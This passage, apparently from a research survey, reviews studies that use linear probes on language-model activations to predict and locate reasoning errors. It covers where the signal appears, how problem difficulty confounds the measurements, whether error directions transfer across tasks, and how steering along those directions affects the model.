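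Probe performance tends to have a broad peak across layers. Subhnil and colleagues trained a probe at each layer of two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters. The AUROC was highest at layer 23 of 36 in both, but its 95% interval there overlapped those of most neighbouring layers. A second measure, of the usable information in the activations, peaked at layer 28 in the smaller model and layer 18 in the larger one. Yuan and colleagues place the signal at 70% to 85% of the network's depth, but their best layer falls in that range for only three of nine models. The best layer is a quarter of the way up in Phi-3.5-mini and halfway up in Llama-3.1-8B.

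Reading the outputs of individual attention heads gets closer to where the signal originates. The MAGS experiments took this approach and found a sparse set of informative heads. Even an informative head may only be copying information that an earlier layer computed.

### Predicting failure and locating it

Most studies of timing label every step of a trace by whether the final answer is correct. Subhnil and colleagues prove that the ideal probe for such labels outputs the average chance of eventual success among traces with the same activations so far. Such a probe can predict failure very well without indicating which step went wrong.

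Suppose a probe gives an incorrect trace an error score of 0.8 at each of its ten steps, and a correct trace 0.2 at each step. The probe separates the two traces perfectly at every step, but its score never changes within the incorrect trace, so it provides no information about where the error is. The score may be high from the start because the problem is hard.

A change in the score does not necessarily mean the model made a mistake. The chance of success can fall when the model chooses a valid method but rarely completes the long calculation it requires, and a wrong step may leave the chance almost unchanged if the model usually notices and corrects it. Predicting failure requires ranking whole traces, but locating the mistake requires ranking the steps within one trace, using labels for each step.

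### Late signals at step boundaries

*LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (Sun, Dong and colleagues, 2026) makes the clearest case for a late signal. The researchers had three versions of Llama 3.1 8B solve GSM8K problems in steps marked "Step 1", "Step 2" and so on, with another marker before the final answer. Each model attempted each problem once, always choosing the most probable token. The researchers read the residual stream at the token just before each marker, so the reading before "Step 1" comes from the end of the prompt, before any reasoning.

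Linear probes predicted which step was about to begin, mostly with over 90% accuracy at the best layer. They also worked reasonably well on answers without numbered steps. If incorrect traces have more steps than correct ones, a difference vector averaged over whole traces will point partly towards later steps, much like the drift with trace length described earlier.

Sun, Dong and colleagues next compared how far the activations move between markers in the instruction-tuned model. From the first marker to the second, the average distance was 170.1 in correct traces and 169.8 in incorrect ones. From the last step to the answer marker, it was 115.0 and 101.6, so incorrect traces moved about 12% less. Equal distances don't rule out an early difference, because two groups can move equally far in different directions. Classifiers are a better test:

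| Input to the classifier | AUROC, averaged over layers |
|---|---|
| Change from the first marker to the second | 0.63 |
| Activations at the first two markers | 0.61 |
| Activation before the answer marker | 0.81 |
| That activation and the last change between steps | 0.83 (peak 0.87, at layer 29) |

The late features also beat simpler predictors. They averaged 0.85 at the best layer over three training runs, compared with 0.65 for the number of steps alone and 0.77 for features of the model's output at step boundaries, such as the uncertainty of its next-token prediction. The late features still scored about 0.85 when the researchers resampled the traces to balance their lengths, so length is not the main explanation for their performance.

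The early scores are probably somewhat too low. A linear classifier given both activations can compute their difference, so with enough data it should do at least as well as one given only the difference. The classifier given both did slightly worse, which suggests it had too many inputs for the number of examples. Sun, Dong and colleagues describe compressing only the late features, to 128 principal components. In their tests, compression raised the score for the final activation by about 0.02, far less than the gap between the early and late scores.

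The last step of a GSM8K solution usually contains the result, and the answer marker only introduces a restatement of it. A probe applied this late therefore classifies a finished calculation, which can help in deciding whether to trust the answer but can't warn of a mistake before it happens.

The results also give little evidence that the signal is concentrated at a particular depth. If the peak is 0.87 and the average over layers is 0.83, at most three layers could have been at chance, so the signal is readable through nearly the whole network. The best layer for the late features was layer 29 in the main run but layer 21 in the average over three runs.

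The study has only one trace per problem, so it cannot compare a correct and an incorrect attempt at the same problem. Difficulty alone doesn't easily explain the rise from 0.63 to 0.83, since the model has already read the whole problem by the first marker. But a problem's difficulty may also become more apparent as the model works.

The classifier's score depended heavily on the dataset and the answer format. After training on GSM8K, it scored 0.87 on GSM8K, 0.73 on MATH-500 and 0.64 on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects. On GSM8K answers without a prescribed format, it scored 0.60. This last drop is the most informative because the model and the source of the problems stayed the same.

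#### Steering towards the average correct path

Sun, Dong and colleagues also used the readings to correct the model. For each step number, they averaged the activations over correct traces in a space of 128 principal components, and treated the sequence of averages as an ideal path. At each marker they measured the distance from the current activation to the path. They intervened if this distance exceeded one threshold or the running total of distances exceeded another. If the thresholds were 5 for a single distance and 8 for the total, three successive distances of 3 would trigger a correction at the third step, when the total reaches 9. The correction moves the activation towards the path along the 32 leading components. It resembles the correction in MAGS, but uses a different centre for each step.

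Accuracy rose from 75.4% to 83.0% on six-step problems and from 67.7% to 75.4% on seven-step problems, but hardly changed on problems with five steps or fewer. The percentages match an increase from 129 to 142 correct answers out of 171 for six steps, and from 44 to 49 out of 65 for seven. The seven-step gain is too small to be significant at the 5% level, even if steering made no correct answers wrong.

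Sun, Dong and colleagues attribute the pattern to late divergence, since short traces have little time to diverge. But longer problems also have more failures to repair and more markers at which the method can act, so a similar pattern could appear even if errors began at random points.

### Finding the step after which recovery fails

Subhnil and colleagues tested location directly. They collected 144,000 traces from each Qwen3 model on 35,854 hard maths problems, and divided the traces into steps of at least 400 tokens. For the incorrect traces, they sampled 8 or 16 continuations from the bare question and from about 60% of the steps. If $V_t$ is the share of continuations from step $t$ that end correctly, the best reachable value is

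$$V_t^{*} = \max_{t' \ge t} V_{t'}$$

that is, the highest success rate at the current step or any later one in the same trace. The trace counts as unrecoverable from the first step at which $V_t^{*}$ is 0.1 or less. Three incorrect traces might have these success rates:

| Trace | Question | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | capability gap |
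| B | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | lost at step 4 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.25 | near miss |

Trace A is a capability gap, because no continuation succeeds even from the question. Trace B is lost partway. No continuation from step 2 succeeds, but a quarter of those from step 3 do, so $V_2^{*}$ is 0.25. The trace is no longer recoverable at step 4, its point of no return (the "PIT step" in the paper). Trace C is a near miss, because it remains recoverable throughout but still ends in a wrong answer. For the 8-billion-parameter model, about 53% of the incorrect traces were capability gaps, 38% were lost partway and 9% were near misses.

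The point of no return differs from the first invalid step that human annotators mark. It depends on how this model tends to continue, and a continuation counts as a success even if it reaches the right answer by a faulty argument.

#### Which failures the probe misses

Subhnil and colleagues trained their main probe, a small transformer that reads two layers, on final answers. It detected incorrect traces with an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.77 to 0.78 for a classifier that used only features of the text. The difference is statistically significant but smaller than the 0.05 gain in AUROC that the researchers had set in advance as the minimum they would credit to the activations.

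They then counted an incorrect trace as missed if, at the final step, the probe gave it at least a 50% chance of being correct. In the larger model, the probe missed 81% of the traces that were lost partway and 47% of the near misses. The cutoff partly explains these high rates. About 83% of all traces were correct, so a trace with twice the average risk of error would still be above the cutoff, with a predicted chance of success of about 65%.

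The cutoff doesn't explain why near misses were easier to detect, and neither do trace length, problem difficulty, the position of the answer or the success rate from the bare question. After adjustment for those last four factors, the difference in miss rates was still 12.5 percentage points in the larger model, though only 3.7 in the smaller one.

This may be because the probe measures the model's uncertainty. In a near miss, continuations from the last tested step still lead to both right and wrong answers. In a trace that goes wrong partway through, nearly all continuations fail, and they may well agree on the same wrong answer. A probe that responds to uncertainty would flag the near miss but not the other trace. Subhnil and colleagues did not test this explanation.

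The ordering also depends on how the probe is trained, so an error score has no fixed meaning across kinds of failure, even for the same activations. The second probe, which learned partly from success rates, ranked near misses as more likely to be correct than traces lost partway, reversing the main probe's order. The researchers think the training target itself causes this reversal, because the success rate at the last tested step is by definition above 0.1 in a near miss and at or below 0.1 in a lost trace. The second probe was also slightly worse at detecting errors in general.

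#### Failure to find the step

If the main probe responded to the event that made recovery impossible, its predicted chance of success should drop at that step. In the larger model, the prediction was 3.5 percentage points lower at the point of no return than at other steps of the same trace, but only 0.5 points lower than at steps in similar relative positions. In the smaller model, there was no difference in the second comparison.

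The researchers compared several probes with a rule that ignores activations. For a trace with $L$ steps, numbered from 0, the rule predicts

$$t = \text{round}\big(f\,(L-1)\big)$$

where $f$ is a single number fitted on other traces. With $f = 0.75$ and 17 steps, it predicts step 12. The rule works because the point of no return tends to come late, at a median of 70% of the way through the trace in the smaller model and 75% in the larger. A prediction counts as a hit if it is within two steps of the measured point.

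One test used a probe trained on final answers and took the largest drop in its predicted value as the point of no return. In the smaller model, this method found the right place in 30% of lost traces, or 34% when it also used information about the next-token probabilities, compared with 48% for the length rule. This is direct evidence that predicting failure and locating it are different abilities.

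Training probes to locate the error improved their accuracy, but single probes still did worse than the length rule. A probe that read the complete trace and was trained to identify the erroneous step was right in 46.3% of 2,289 held-out traces, compared with 46.9% for the rule. It fell below the rule in all ten training runs. Averaging five such probes beat the rule by 2.6 percentage points under one training scheme but gave no clear gain under another. In the larger model, the only probe tested was right in 43% of cases, compared with 50% for the rule.

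The activations may still contain the information despite these failures. The success rates used to label error locations come from few samples, so many of the labels are uncertain. A software bug also made the probes read up to 512 tokens before the intended position, which can be more than a whole step. In about half of the traces, the reading for the final step came from an earlier one. Such shifts should harm location more than detection, because a trace's overall score can still be accurate when a reading comes from the wrong step. Subhnil and colleagues consider the noisy labels the greater problem. The small gain from averaging suggests that the probes had learned something beyond length.

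Some uncertainty is unavoidable for a probe that runs while the model is still writing. After step 2 of trace B, recovery depends on what the model happens to write at step 3. Two traces that are identical through step 2 could have different points of no return, and a probe could not distinguish them from their shared text.

### Evidence for an early signal

Other studies find that success is predictable almost immediately. Yuan and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.79 from the first step. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026), a study of how probe scores change during reasoning, finds that prediction of maths errors is close to its best after about 5% of the trace. In *Geometric Signatures of Reasoning* (2026), probes reached 0.88 both after 20% of the response and on the full response for a model with 0.5 billion parameters. The corresponding scores were 0.77 and 0.85 with 1.5 billion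 parameters, and 0.88 and 0.90 with 7 billion.

*Knowing Before Saying* (2025) predicts success from the prompt, before the model has written anything. Like the earlier probe for coding tasks, its method can identify problems the model is likely to fail but cannot distinguish a good attempt from a bad one at the same problem.

#### Problem difficulty

The same limitation may apply to much of the early signal within traces. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* makes this precise by dividing all pairs of a correct and an incorrect trace into pairs from the same problem and pairs from different problems:

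$$\text{AUROC} = \lambda\,A_{\text{within}} + (1-\lambda)\,A_{\text{between}}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the share of pairs from the same problem, and the two $A$ terms are the AUROCs for same-problem and different-problem pairs. The study by Sun, Dong and colleagues uses one trace per problem, so $\lambda$ is zero and the overall AUROC includes no comparisons between attempts at the same problem.

*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent that attempted two software tasks ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. A predictor that gives every attempt its task's failure rate, 0.1 or 0.9, can be scored on the 10 × 10 = 100 pairs of a failed and a successful attempt. The 18 pairs from the same task are ties, and the predictor ranks 81 of the other 82 correctly.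 Ties count as half, so the overall AUROC is (9 + 81)/100 = 0.90, although the predictor has no information about any single attempt.

*It's the Problem, Not the Path* rebuilt a published probe. On the first four tokens of a trace, the probe had an overall AUROC of 0.849, but only 0.496 among traces of the same problem. The overall AUROC fell to about 0.55 by token 32.

A probe trained to ignore differences between problems did slightly better within problems, reaching 0.56 at token 32. Most of the remaining signal came from three of the 22 problems tested. In two of these, the failed traces were four to six times shorter than the successful ones, apparently because the model sometimes answered without reasoning. This behavior is visible from the first tokens, but it is not a general sign of error.

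He, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories*, found a similar drop in four other models. They sampled 32 traces per question and read the last layer's activations 15% of the way through each trace. Averaged over the models, the AUROC fell from 0.68 across questions to 0.55 within questions on GSM8K, from 0.66 to 0.51 on MATH-500, and from 0.72 to 0.52 on a set of logic puzzles. One exception was a version of Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, whose AUROC on GSM8K fell only from 0.63 to 0.62.

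Difficulty can contribute more to the signal when it varies more across problems. If a model solves half of the problems 90% of the time and the other half 80% of the time, knowing which half a problem belongs to predicts correctness with an AUROC of only 0.60. If the rates are 95% and 35%, the AUROC is 0.83. A narrow range of difficulty could therefore partly explain why the early features of Sun, Dong and colleagues scored only 0.63. It can't be the full explanation, because He and colleagues obtained 0.72 across questions with the same Llama model on GSM8K.

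Measuring progress as a percentage can also inflate early scores. The 15% point is token 30 in a 200-token trace and token 150 in a 1,000-token trace, so a probe that detects position can infer the trace's final length, which isn't available during generation. *Geometric Signatures of Reasoning* still obtained scores of 0.88, 0.80 and 0.84 when it read every response at token 64, so length doesn't explain its early signal. Question difficulty still could, because the paper used only 86 questions with three responses each, and for most questions the three responses were all correct or all incorrect.

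With the 48-token window described earlier, Kirin predicted whether answers to logic questions would be correct with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.641 for a text classifier given the prompt and the same tokens. Only 45 of the 412 answers were incorrect, and this comparison did not hold the question fixed.

#### Different models

Some of the disagreement may reflect real differences between models. Yuan and colleagues found that probe scores for correct and incorrect traces were furthest apart at the first step in Qwen2.5-3B, while in Qwen2.5-7B the gap grew from 0.11 to 0.38 over the trace. These comparisons pool different problems, so the smaller model's early gap could come from differences in problem difficulty.

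Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues avoided this by comparing repeated attempts by the same agent at the same software task. Their predictors used visible behaviour, such as error messages and repeated actions, instead of activations. For agents based on Llama 3 models, the AUROC within tasks rose from 0.52 after two turns to 0.65 after twenty. For an agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B, it stayed between 0.49 and 0.50 over the same period. Giving the Llama predictor the same features as the Qwen predictor hardly changed its results. The Llama agents failed in 83% of their runs and the Qwen agent in 52%, but they worked on different tasks with different software, so model strength is only one possible reason for the difference in AUROC.

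#### Different labels

Subhnil and colleagues define three kinds of failure, which suggest how an early and a late signal could coexist. If most failures are capability gaps, a probe that detects difficult problems can predict many of them from the prompt. Traces lost partway typically fail about three-quarters of the way through, so a signal specific to the attempt would appear late. In near misses, the outcome is not settled until the end.

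This account predicts a curve that starts high, dips as information about the question fades, and rises again near the answer. He et al. observed this shape on GSM8K in both models they tested, using a probe trained across questions. When forced to answer at the start of the trace, the models were almost never right, so the early signal cannot come from an answer they had already reached.

Subhnil and colleagues' main probe fits the account less well. In the larger model, it missed 80% of capability gaps and almost the same share of traces lost partway, so it was not simply detecting problems beyond the model's ability. A separate classifier, which used the activity of a transcoder's features, distinguished problems labelled as capability gaps from those with traces lost partway with an AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.67 for the best predictor without activations and 0.65 for the same kind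 of classifier on ordinary activations.

#### Readable late, changeable early

He and colleagues also trained a separate direction for each phase of the trace, comparing only correct and incorrect traces of the same question. The directions separated the two groups better in later phases, and in the last phase the AUROC within questions ranged from 0.61 to 0.94 across models and datasets. An attempt-specific signal therefore exists, but different phases needed different directions, which is a reason to doubt that one fixed vector captures it throughout a trace.

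Steering showed the opposite pattern. In Llama 3.1 8B, moving activations along the first phase's direction raised accuracy on GSM8K from 79.3% to 83.3%, while using the fourth or fifth phase's direction changed no outcomes. The reported percentages fit a test of 150 problems in which early steering corrected ten answers and spoiled four, so the gain is uncertain. Late steering probably had no effect because the model has usually written the numbers that determine its answer by the last phase, and changing an activation does not change text already written.

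## Whether one error subspace serves different tasks

Li and colleagues leave open whether a subspace that MAGS fits on arithmetic would also work on symbolic reasoning. If all reasoning errors share one subspace, the error directions of different tasks should align, and a probe trained on one task should detect errors on another. Researchers have tested both predictions, mostly on short factual answers rather than long reasoning traces, and the two tests often give conflicting results.

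### Measuring alignment

The usual measure of alignment between two directions $u$ and $v$ is the cosine of the angle between them, $u\cdot v/(\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert)$. For two subspaces, it generalises to a set of principal angles. If the rows of $B_1$ and $B_2$ are perpendicular unit directions, the singular values of $B_1B_2^\top$ are the cosines of these angles. For example, let one plane contain (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and another contain (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0.6, 0.8). Then

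$$B_1B_2^\top=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0.6\end{pmatrix}$$

and the principal angles are 0 and 53 degrees. The planes share one direction and partly agree on a second.

Two tasks can share an error subspace even when the cosine similarity between their average difference vectors is low. Suppose both tasks have the same two kinds of error, which shift activations along perpendicular axes, but one task has mostly the first kind and the other mostly the second. Their average difference vectors are then nearly perpendicular, although both tasks have the same two-dimensional error subspace.

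The cosine between two random directions in $d$ dimensions averages zero, with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt d$. For $d = 4096$ this is 0.016, so a cosine of 0.2 is small but about 13 standard deviations above chance. The chance baseline is higher for subspaces, because the smallest principal angle is the angle between the best-matching pair of directions, one from each subspace. For two random four-dimensional subspaces of a 128-dimensional head output, the cosine of that angle is typically about 0.27.

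These baselines assume that all directions are equally likely, which is not true of activations. In the earlier example, 4 of 128 coordinates have 20 times the variance of the others. The cosine between two random vectors with those variances has a standard deviation of about 0.20, compared with 0.09 if the variances were equal. As in the tests of rank, differences between pairs of correct traces would give a better baseline.

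Shared axes can also create real alignment that is unrelated to error. If errors add (0, 2, 0) in one task and (0, 0, 2) in another, and incorrect traces are longer in both, length might add (3, 0, 0) to each difference vector. The resulting vectors, (3, 2, 0) and (3, 0, 2), have a cosine of 0.69, even though the error components are perpendicular.

### Why alignment and transfer can disagree

Probes can look unrelated even when errors shift the activations identically. In the earlier worked comparison, an error added (1, 1), the coordinates had variances of 4 and 0.25, and the best probe was (0.25, 4). Call that task A, and let task B have the same error shift but the opposite variances, 0.25 and 4. Its best probe is (4, 0.25). The results on task B are:

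| Probe | Cosine with task B's own probe | AUROC on task B |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on B | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Trained on A | 0.12 | 0.65 |
| Trained on both | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The probe from task A relies on the second coordinate because it has little noise in A, but that coordinate is noisy in B. Two tasks can therefore share an error direction even if their probes have low cosine similarity and transfer poorly.

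Nearly perpendicular probes can also give nearly the same scores. For example, the probes (1, 3, 0) and (1, 0, 3) have a cosine of 0.1. On data whose coordinates have variances of 100, 0.01 and 0.01, almost all the variation in both scores comes from the first coordinate, so the scores have a correlation above 0.99.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, therefore weight the cosine by the covariance $\Sigma$ of the test data:

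$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A,w_B)=\frac{w_A^\top\Sigma\,w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top\Sigma\,w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top\Sigma\,w_B}}$$

Across pairs of truthfulness datasets in Llama-3.3-70B, the correlation between two probes' scores on the same data explained 98% of the variation in transfer AUROC, while the plain cosine between the probes explained 56%. The activations had an effective dimension below 100 in a residual stream of 8,192 numbers, so a probe's weights could change in most directions, altering its cosine with another probe, without much effect on its scores.

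*Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte, 2026) derives this relationship for balanced groups with normally distributed scores. If $s$ is the gap between the two groups' average scores under the transferred probe, divided by the standard deviation within a group, then the AUROC is $\Phi(s/\sqrt2)$. If the target task's own probe separates the groups almost perfectly, the weighted cosine is close to $s/\sqrt{4+s^2}$. Both curves flatten similarly as $s$ grows, so plotting one against the other gives nearly a straight line. For example, a weighted cosine of 0.5 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.79.

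Reasoning errors rarely meet the condition of near-perfect separation. If the best linear probe on the target task has an AUROC of 0.80, the exact formula gives a transfer AUROC of about 0.65 for a weighted cosine of 0.5. The relationship is also weaker for difference-of-means directions, for which the share of variation explained fell to 79%. The weighted cosine compares a probe with a good detector for the target task, so it explains transfer mathematically without showing whether the two tasks' errors have a common cause.

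### Seven tasks with different probes

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Know More Than They Show*, found that error detectors generalise only between tasks that require similar skills. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, then examined the geometry. They used four sets of general questions (TriviaQA, NQ, SimpleQA and SQuAD), one of biology questions (BioASQ) and two of maths word problems (SVAMP and GSM8K). Three models with up to 8 billion parameters answered the questions, and another language model graded the answers. For each task, the researchers trained a logistic-regression probe on the activation at or just before the token that ends the answer.

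In Qwen2.5-7B, the main model, probes transferred well among TriviaQA, NQ and SimpleQA but lost substantial performance between most other pairs of tasks. The cosine similarity between probes was above 0.7 for TriviaQA and NQ and below 0.5 for most other pairs, and its correlation with transfer performance was 0.59. With a penalty that sets most weights to zero, probes for most pairs of tasks shared less than 15% of their nonzero coordinates.

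They then tried to rebuild each task's probe from the other six:

$$\theta=\sum_{j=1}^{6}\alpha_j\theta_j$$

Here $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_6$ are the other tasks' probes, and the researchers fitted the weights $\alpha_j$ on labelled examples from the target task. The rebuilt probes still did worse than the target task's own probe, as did a probe trained on all the data from the six other tasks. A nonlinear detector that could route each example to one of 16 small networks did no better.

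Azizian and colleagues conclude that models have several "geometries of truth" that cannot be reconciled. The word "orthogonal" in their title is too strong, since cosines between random directions in Qwen's 3,584 dimensions have a standard deviation of only 0.017. Two directions with a cosine of 0.3 would be far from aligned, but still much closer than random directions typically are.

Some of their supporting arguments are also weaker than they seem. In the example with identical error shifts, task B's probe is not a multiple of task A's, so the attempt to rebuild it would fail there too. They also found that adding the separately trained probes worked about as well as training one probe on all the tasks, and argue that overlapping probes would have interfered with each other. But adding two identical probes gives the same ranking as either one. In the example, (0.25, 4) plus (4, 0.25)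 points along (1, 1), the same direction as the jointly trained probe. Finally, their plots show activations clustering by task rather than by correctness. This is compatible with a shared error shift, because moving all of a task's activations by a constant doesn't change the AUROC within that task.

The strongest result is that probes trained on six tasks don't work fully on the seventh. More varied training data should help a probe find a shared signal if that signal is strong relative to the task-specific ones. Someone who wants to detect errors on a new task therefore can't rely on a detector trained on other tasks.

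### Directions from fifty examples

Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) reported still lower cosines in *Correctness Is a Direction*. They used five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and three benchmarks: ARC-Challenge, biology questions from MMLU, and TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. The researchers supplied right and wrong answer options and computed each direction as the difference between the mean activations for the two, using about fifty questions or fewer. No pair of directions had a cosine above about 0.31, and in Llama-3.1-8B none exceeded 0.10.

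Noise alone could account for much of this separation. Armstrong and colleagues report the length of the average difference vector divided by the typical standard deviation per coordinate, a ratio $S$. With $N$ examples, noise contributes about $d/N$ to $S^2$, so two independent estimates of the same direction have an expected cosine of roughly

$$1-\frac{d/N}{S^2}$$

For Llama-3.1-8B, $d = 4096$, $N = 50$ and $S = 11.2$, so even perfectly shared directions would have an observed cosine of about 0.35 rather than 1. The estimates for biology should be noisier still, because MMLU provides only 10 to 30 examples per subject for this purpose.

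The transfer results support this reading. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the ARC and biology directions had a cosine similarity below 0.16, but choosing biology answers with the ARC direction was 20 points more accurate than using the model's answer probabilities. The direction fitted to biology gave no improvement. Transfer to HellaSwag, a sentence-completion benchmark, lowered accuracy by 11 to 27 points in all three models tested.

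Armstrong and colleagues also compared the directions with a baseline that scored each option separately, by the average log-probability the model gave its text. Choosing the option furthest along the direction fitted to each benchmark raised accuracy over this baseline by 10 to 32 points on ARC-Challenge and by 38 to 52 points on TruthfulQA, though a model that saw all the options together might have done better than the baseline. The advantage disappeared when the model wrote its own answers. On TriviaQA, using the ARC direction to choose among five generated answers gave 35.3% accuracy, compared with 36.0% when the model picked the most probable token at each step. Armstrong and colleagues attribute this to the different format of the generated answers.

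*Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) reports that adding activations to output-based predictors raised the AUROC by only 0.002 to 0.060, depending on the task and model. If the output already provides most of the information about errors, a direction that works across knowledge tasks may largely reflect the probability the model assigns to an answer.

### What joint training finds

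Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues reply that poor transfer between pairs of tasks doesn't rule out a general direction, since a probe trained on one task may fail to find it. They tested five types of true or false statement (definitional, factual, logical, fictional and ethical) and several kinds of lying. Probes transferred well among the five types of statement but scored only about 0.55 on two kinds of lie. One was sycophantic lying, in which the model changes its answer to match the user's. In the other, the model is prompted to play a dishonest person, so true statements count as lies. A single probe trained on all the domains did well on every one.

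A probe trained on this second kind of lie scored 0.28 on the ordinary statements. Reversing the probe's sign would give 0.72, so the two tasks seem to share an axis, but with the labels reversed. This would count as shared structure for a subspace that ignores sign, like the one in MAGS, but a detector with a fixed sign would fail to transfer between the tasks.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues also extracted directions one at a time by training a probe on all domains, projecting its direction out of the activations, and training the next probe on what remained. The first direction classified examples from each domain with an accuracy of 0.85 to 1.00. After they removed the general directions and those shared by several domains, probes for single domains still worked well on their own domain but were near chance on the others. The researchers conclude that general, partly shared and task-specific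 directions coexist.

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, found a similar contrast between single-task and joint training in factual question answering. Probes trained on one dataset scored 0.39–0.66 on others, while joint training raised this to 0.73–0.91 in instruction-tuned models with at least 1 billion parameters. Within a dataset, detection was best when the classifier used two to eight directions chosen for their covariance with the labels, though this number does not measure the rank of the differences.

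Success in joint training does not establish a common error direction, because a single probe can add up separate directions that the tasks do not share, as in the example of a thousand kinds of error. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that their general directions might be such sums. In their steering test on factual questions, the general direction slightly reduced the model's preference for correct answers, while most task-specific directions increased it.

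The disagreement with Azizian and colleagues is therefore partly about interpretation. Both studies found that a probe trained on every task does well on all of them, and that probes fail badly on some tasks outside their training data. A general direction should also work on tasks that weren't used to find it.

If researchers pool the tasks when they measure performance, a jointly trained probe can score well by recognising the harder tasks, just as it can by recognising hard problems. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which a probe for types of reasoning scored 100% accuracy but fell to chance after the researchers removed the effect of task format. Azizian and colleagues and Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues avoid this problem by scoring each task separately.

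### Families of related errors

Error detectors often transfer best between similar tasks, which suggests that errors fall into families rather than being all of one kind or different for every task. The detectors that Sun, Stolfo and Sachan trained on bare sums worked on written addition steps, and Zhang and colleagues' probes transferred between GSM8K and MATH but much less to logic questions. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) found that a nonlinear probe predicting whether a trace will succeed transferred well in both directions between GSM8K and the much harder OlympiadBench.

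Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) conducted the widest survey, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, which covers 25 tasks. They took activations from a model's written reasoning traces and copied each one into a run where the same model had to answer the question directly. An activation counted as "recovering" if the model then answered correctly. This label doesn't show whether the original trace was correct, because an activation from a failed trace can still produce the right answer.

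Linear probes for this label scored above chance in 587 of 600 transfers between tasks. In Llama 3.1 8B, the average AUROC was 0.84 within a task, 0.71 between tasks of the same reasoning type, and 0.65 between tasks of different types. Transfer between arithmetic and other types was the weakest, with averages of 0.55 to 0.63. The tasks therefore seem to share a signal, but much of the information is specific to a task or reasoning type.

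Some of the shared signal might reflect progress through the trace. A model is more likely to have computed the answer near the end, so the answer may be easier to recover from later activations in every task. Information about progress transfers well between tasks. Sun, Dong and colleagues trained probes for the step number on GSM8K and found that, at the best layer, they were over 85% accurate on MATH-500 and MMLU. The correctness predictor in the same study weakened considerably on both.

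Mehrafarin and Konstas also built a direction for each question from its own recovering and failed activations. When they replaced one activation's direction with this one, Llama's accuracy on direct answers rose from 46% to 85%. Accuracy stayed at 46% when they used the average direction for each task instead. The second result may not be evidence against shared structure within a task, because they selected the recovering activations for leading to the right answer, so each question's direction may largely encode that answer. Averaging over questions with different answers would then remove most of what made the directions useful.

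### Many small subspaces

Reasoning errors can occupy a low-dimensional subspace within each task without doing so across all tasks. If errors in each task occupy four dimensions and no two tasks share any, $m$ tasks occupy $4m$ dimensions. Thirty-two such tasks would fill all 128 dimensions of a head output, and 1,024 would fill a residual stream of 4,096. If all tasks share three of the four dimensions, the total is only $3+m$, or 35 for 32 tasks.

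*Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) provides evidence that a probe needs more dimensions to work across datasets than within one. Within TriviaQA, a few dozen leading directions preserved most of a probe's performance, and even two gave a significant result. Transfer to PopQA, which covers less well-known facts, fell sharply with fewer than 256 directions and disappeared at 16. A handful of directions can therefore look sufficient on one dataset because the information they omit matters only on others. These results don't establish how many dimensions reasoning errors occupy, because they again measure what a classifier needs and the questions are factual.

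A direct test would fit a subspace to per-problem difference vectors from several tasks and measure how much it captures of the difference vectors from a held-out task. If the tasks share one error subspace, a few directions would capture most of the held-out task's error shift. If there are many local subspaces instead, the fitted subspace would capture about as much of that shift as it does of differences between correct traces, even with more tasks added to the fit. None of these studies reports this test for reasoning traces.

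Combining many local subspaces would also make detection harder. Suppose ordinary variation has variance 1 in every direction and an error shifts the activation by 2 along one of them. In a four-dimensional subspace, the squared distance from the centre averages 4 for correct reasoning, with a standard deviation of 2.8, and the error adds 4 on average. Ten separate subspaces of this size have 40 dimensions in total. The error still adds 4, but the standard deviation for correct reasoning rises to 8.9, so the error is much harder to distinguish from ordinary variation. A detector could avoid this by first identifying the task and using only that task's subspace, but it would need labelled traces from every kind of task it might encounter.

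## Whether changing the error direction repairs reasoning

A probe can detect errors along a direction that the model never uses to choose its next token. To test whether the model uses the direction, researchers have to change the activations along it and compare the outcome with an unchanged run.

### What each kind of intervention tests

The simplest intervention adds a multiple of a direction to the activation. If the answers improve, moving along that direction is enough to change the outcome. But a large addition can create activations that never occur in normal use, so the model may not ordinarily rely on that direction even if the intervention works.

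Removing a component tests whether the model relies on it. Removing the error direction should raise accuracy if the direction pushes the model towards wrong steps, but lower it if the direction makes the model write "wait" and go back. In the second case, adding the direction might help, so an experiment that only subtracts could miss a direction that affects reasoning.

Removing an error direction also requires a reference point. Suppose correct traces average 20 along the direction and incorrect ones average 21. Subtracting the whole component moves both to 0, a value neither normally has. Subtracting only the deviation from the correct average, as MAGS does, moves the incorrect traces to 20.

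In patching, researchers copy an activation $h_c$ from a correct trace into another attempt. Copying the whole vector changes much more than the error signal. A narrower patch copies only the component along the error direction $u$:

$$h' = h + \big(u\cdot(h_c-h)\big)\,u$$

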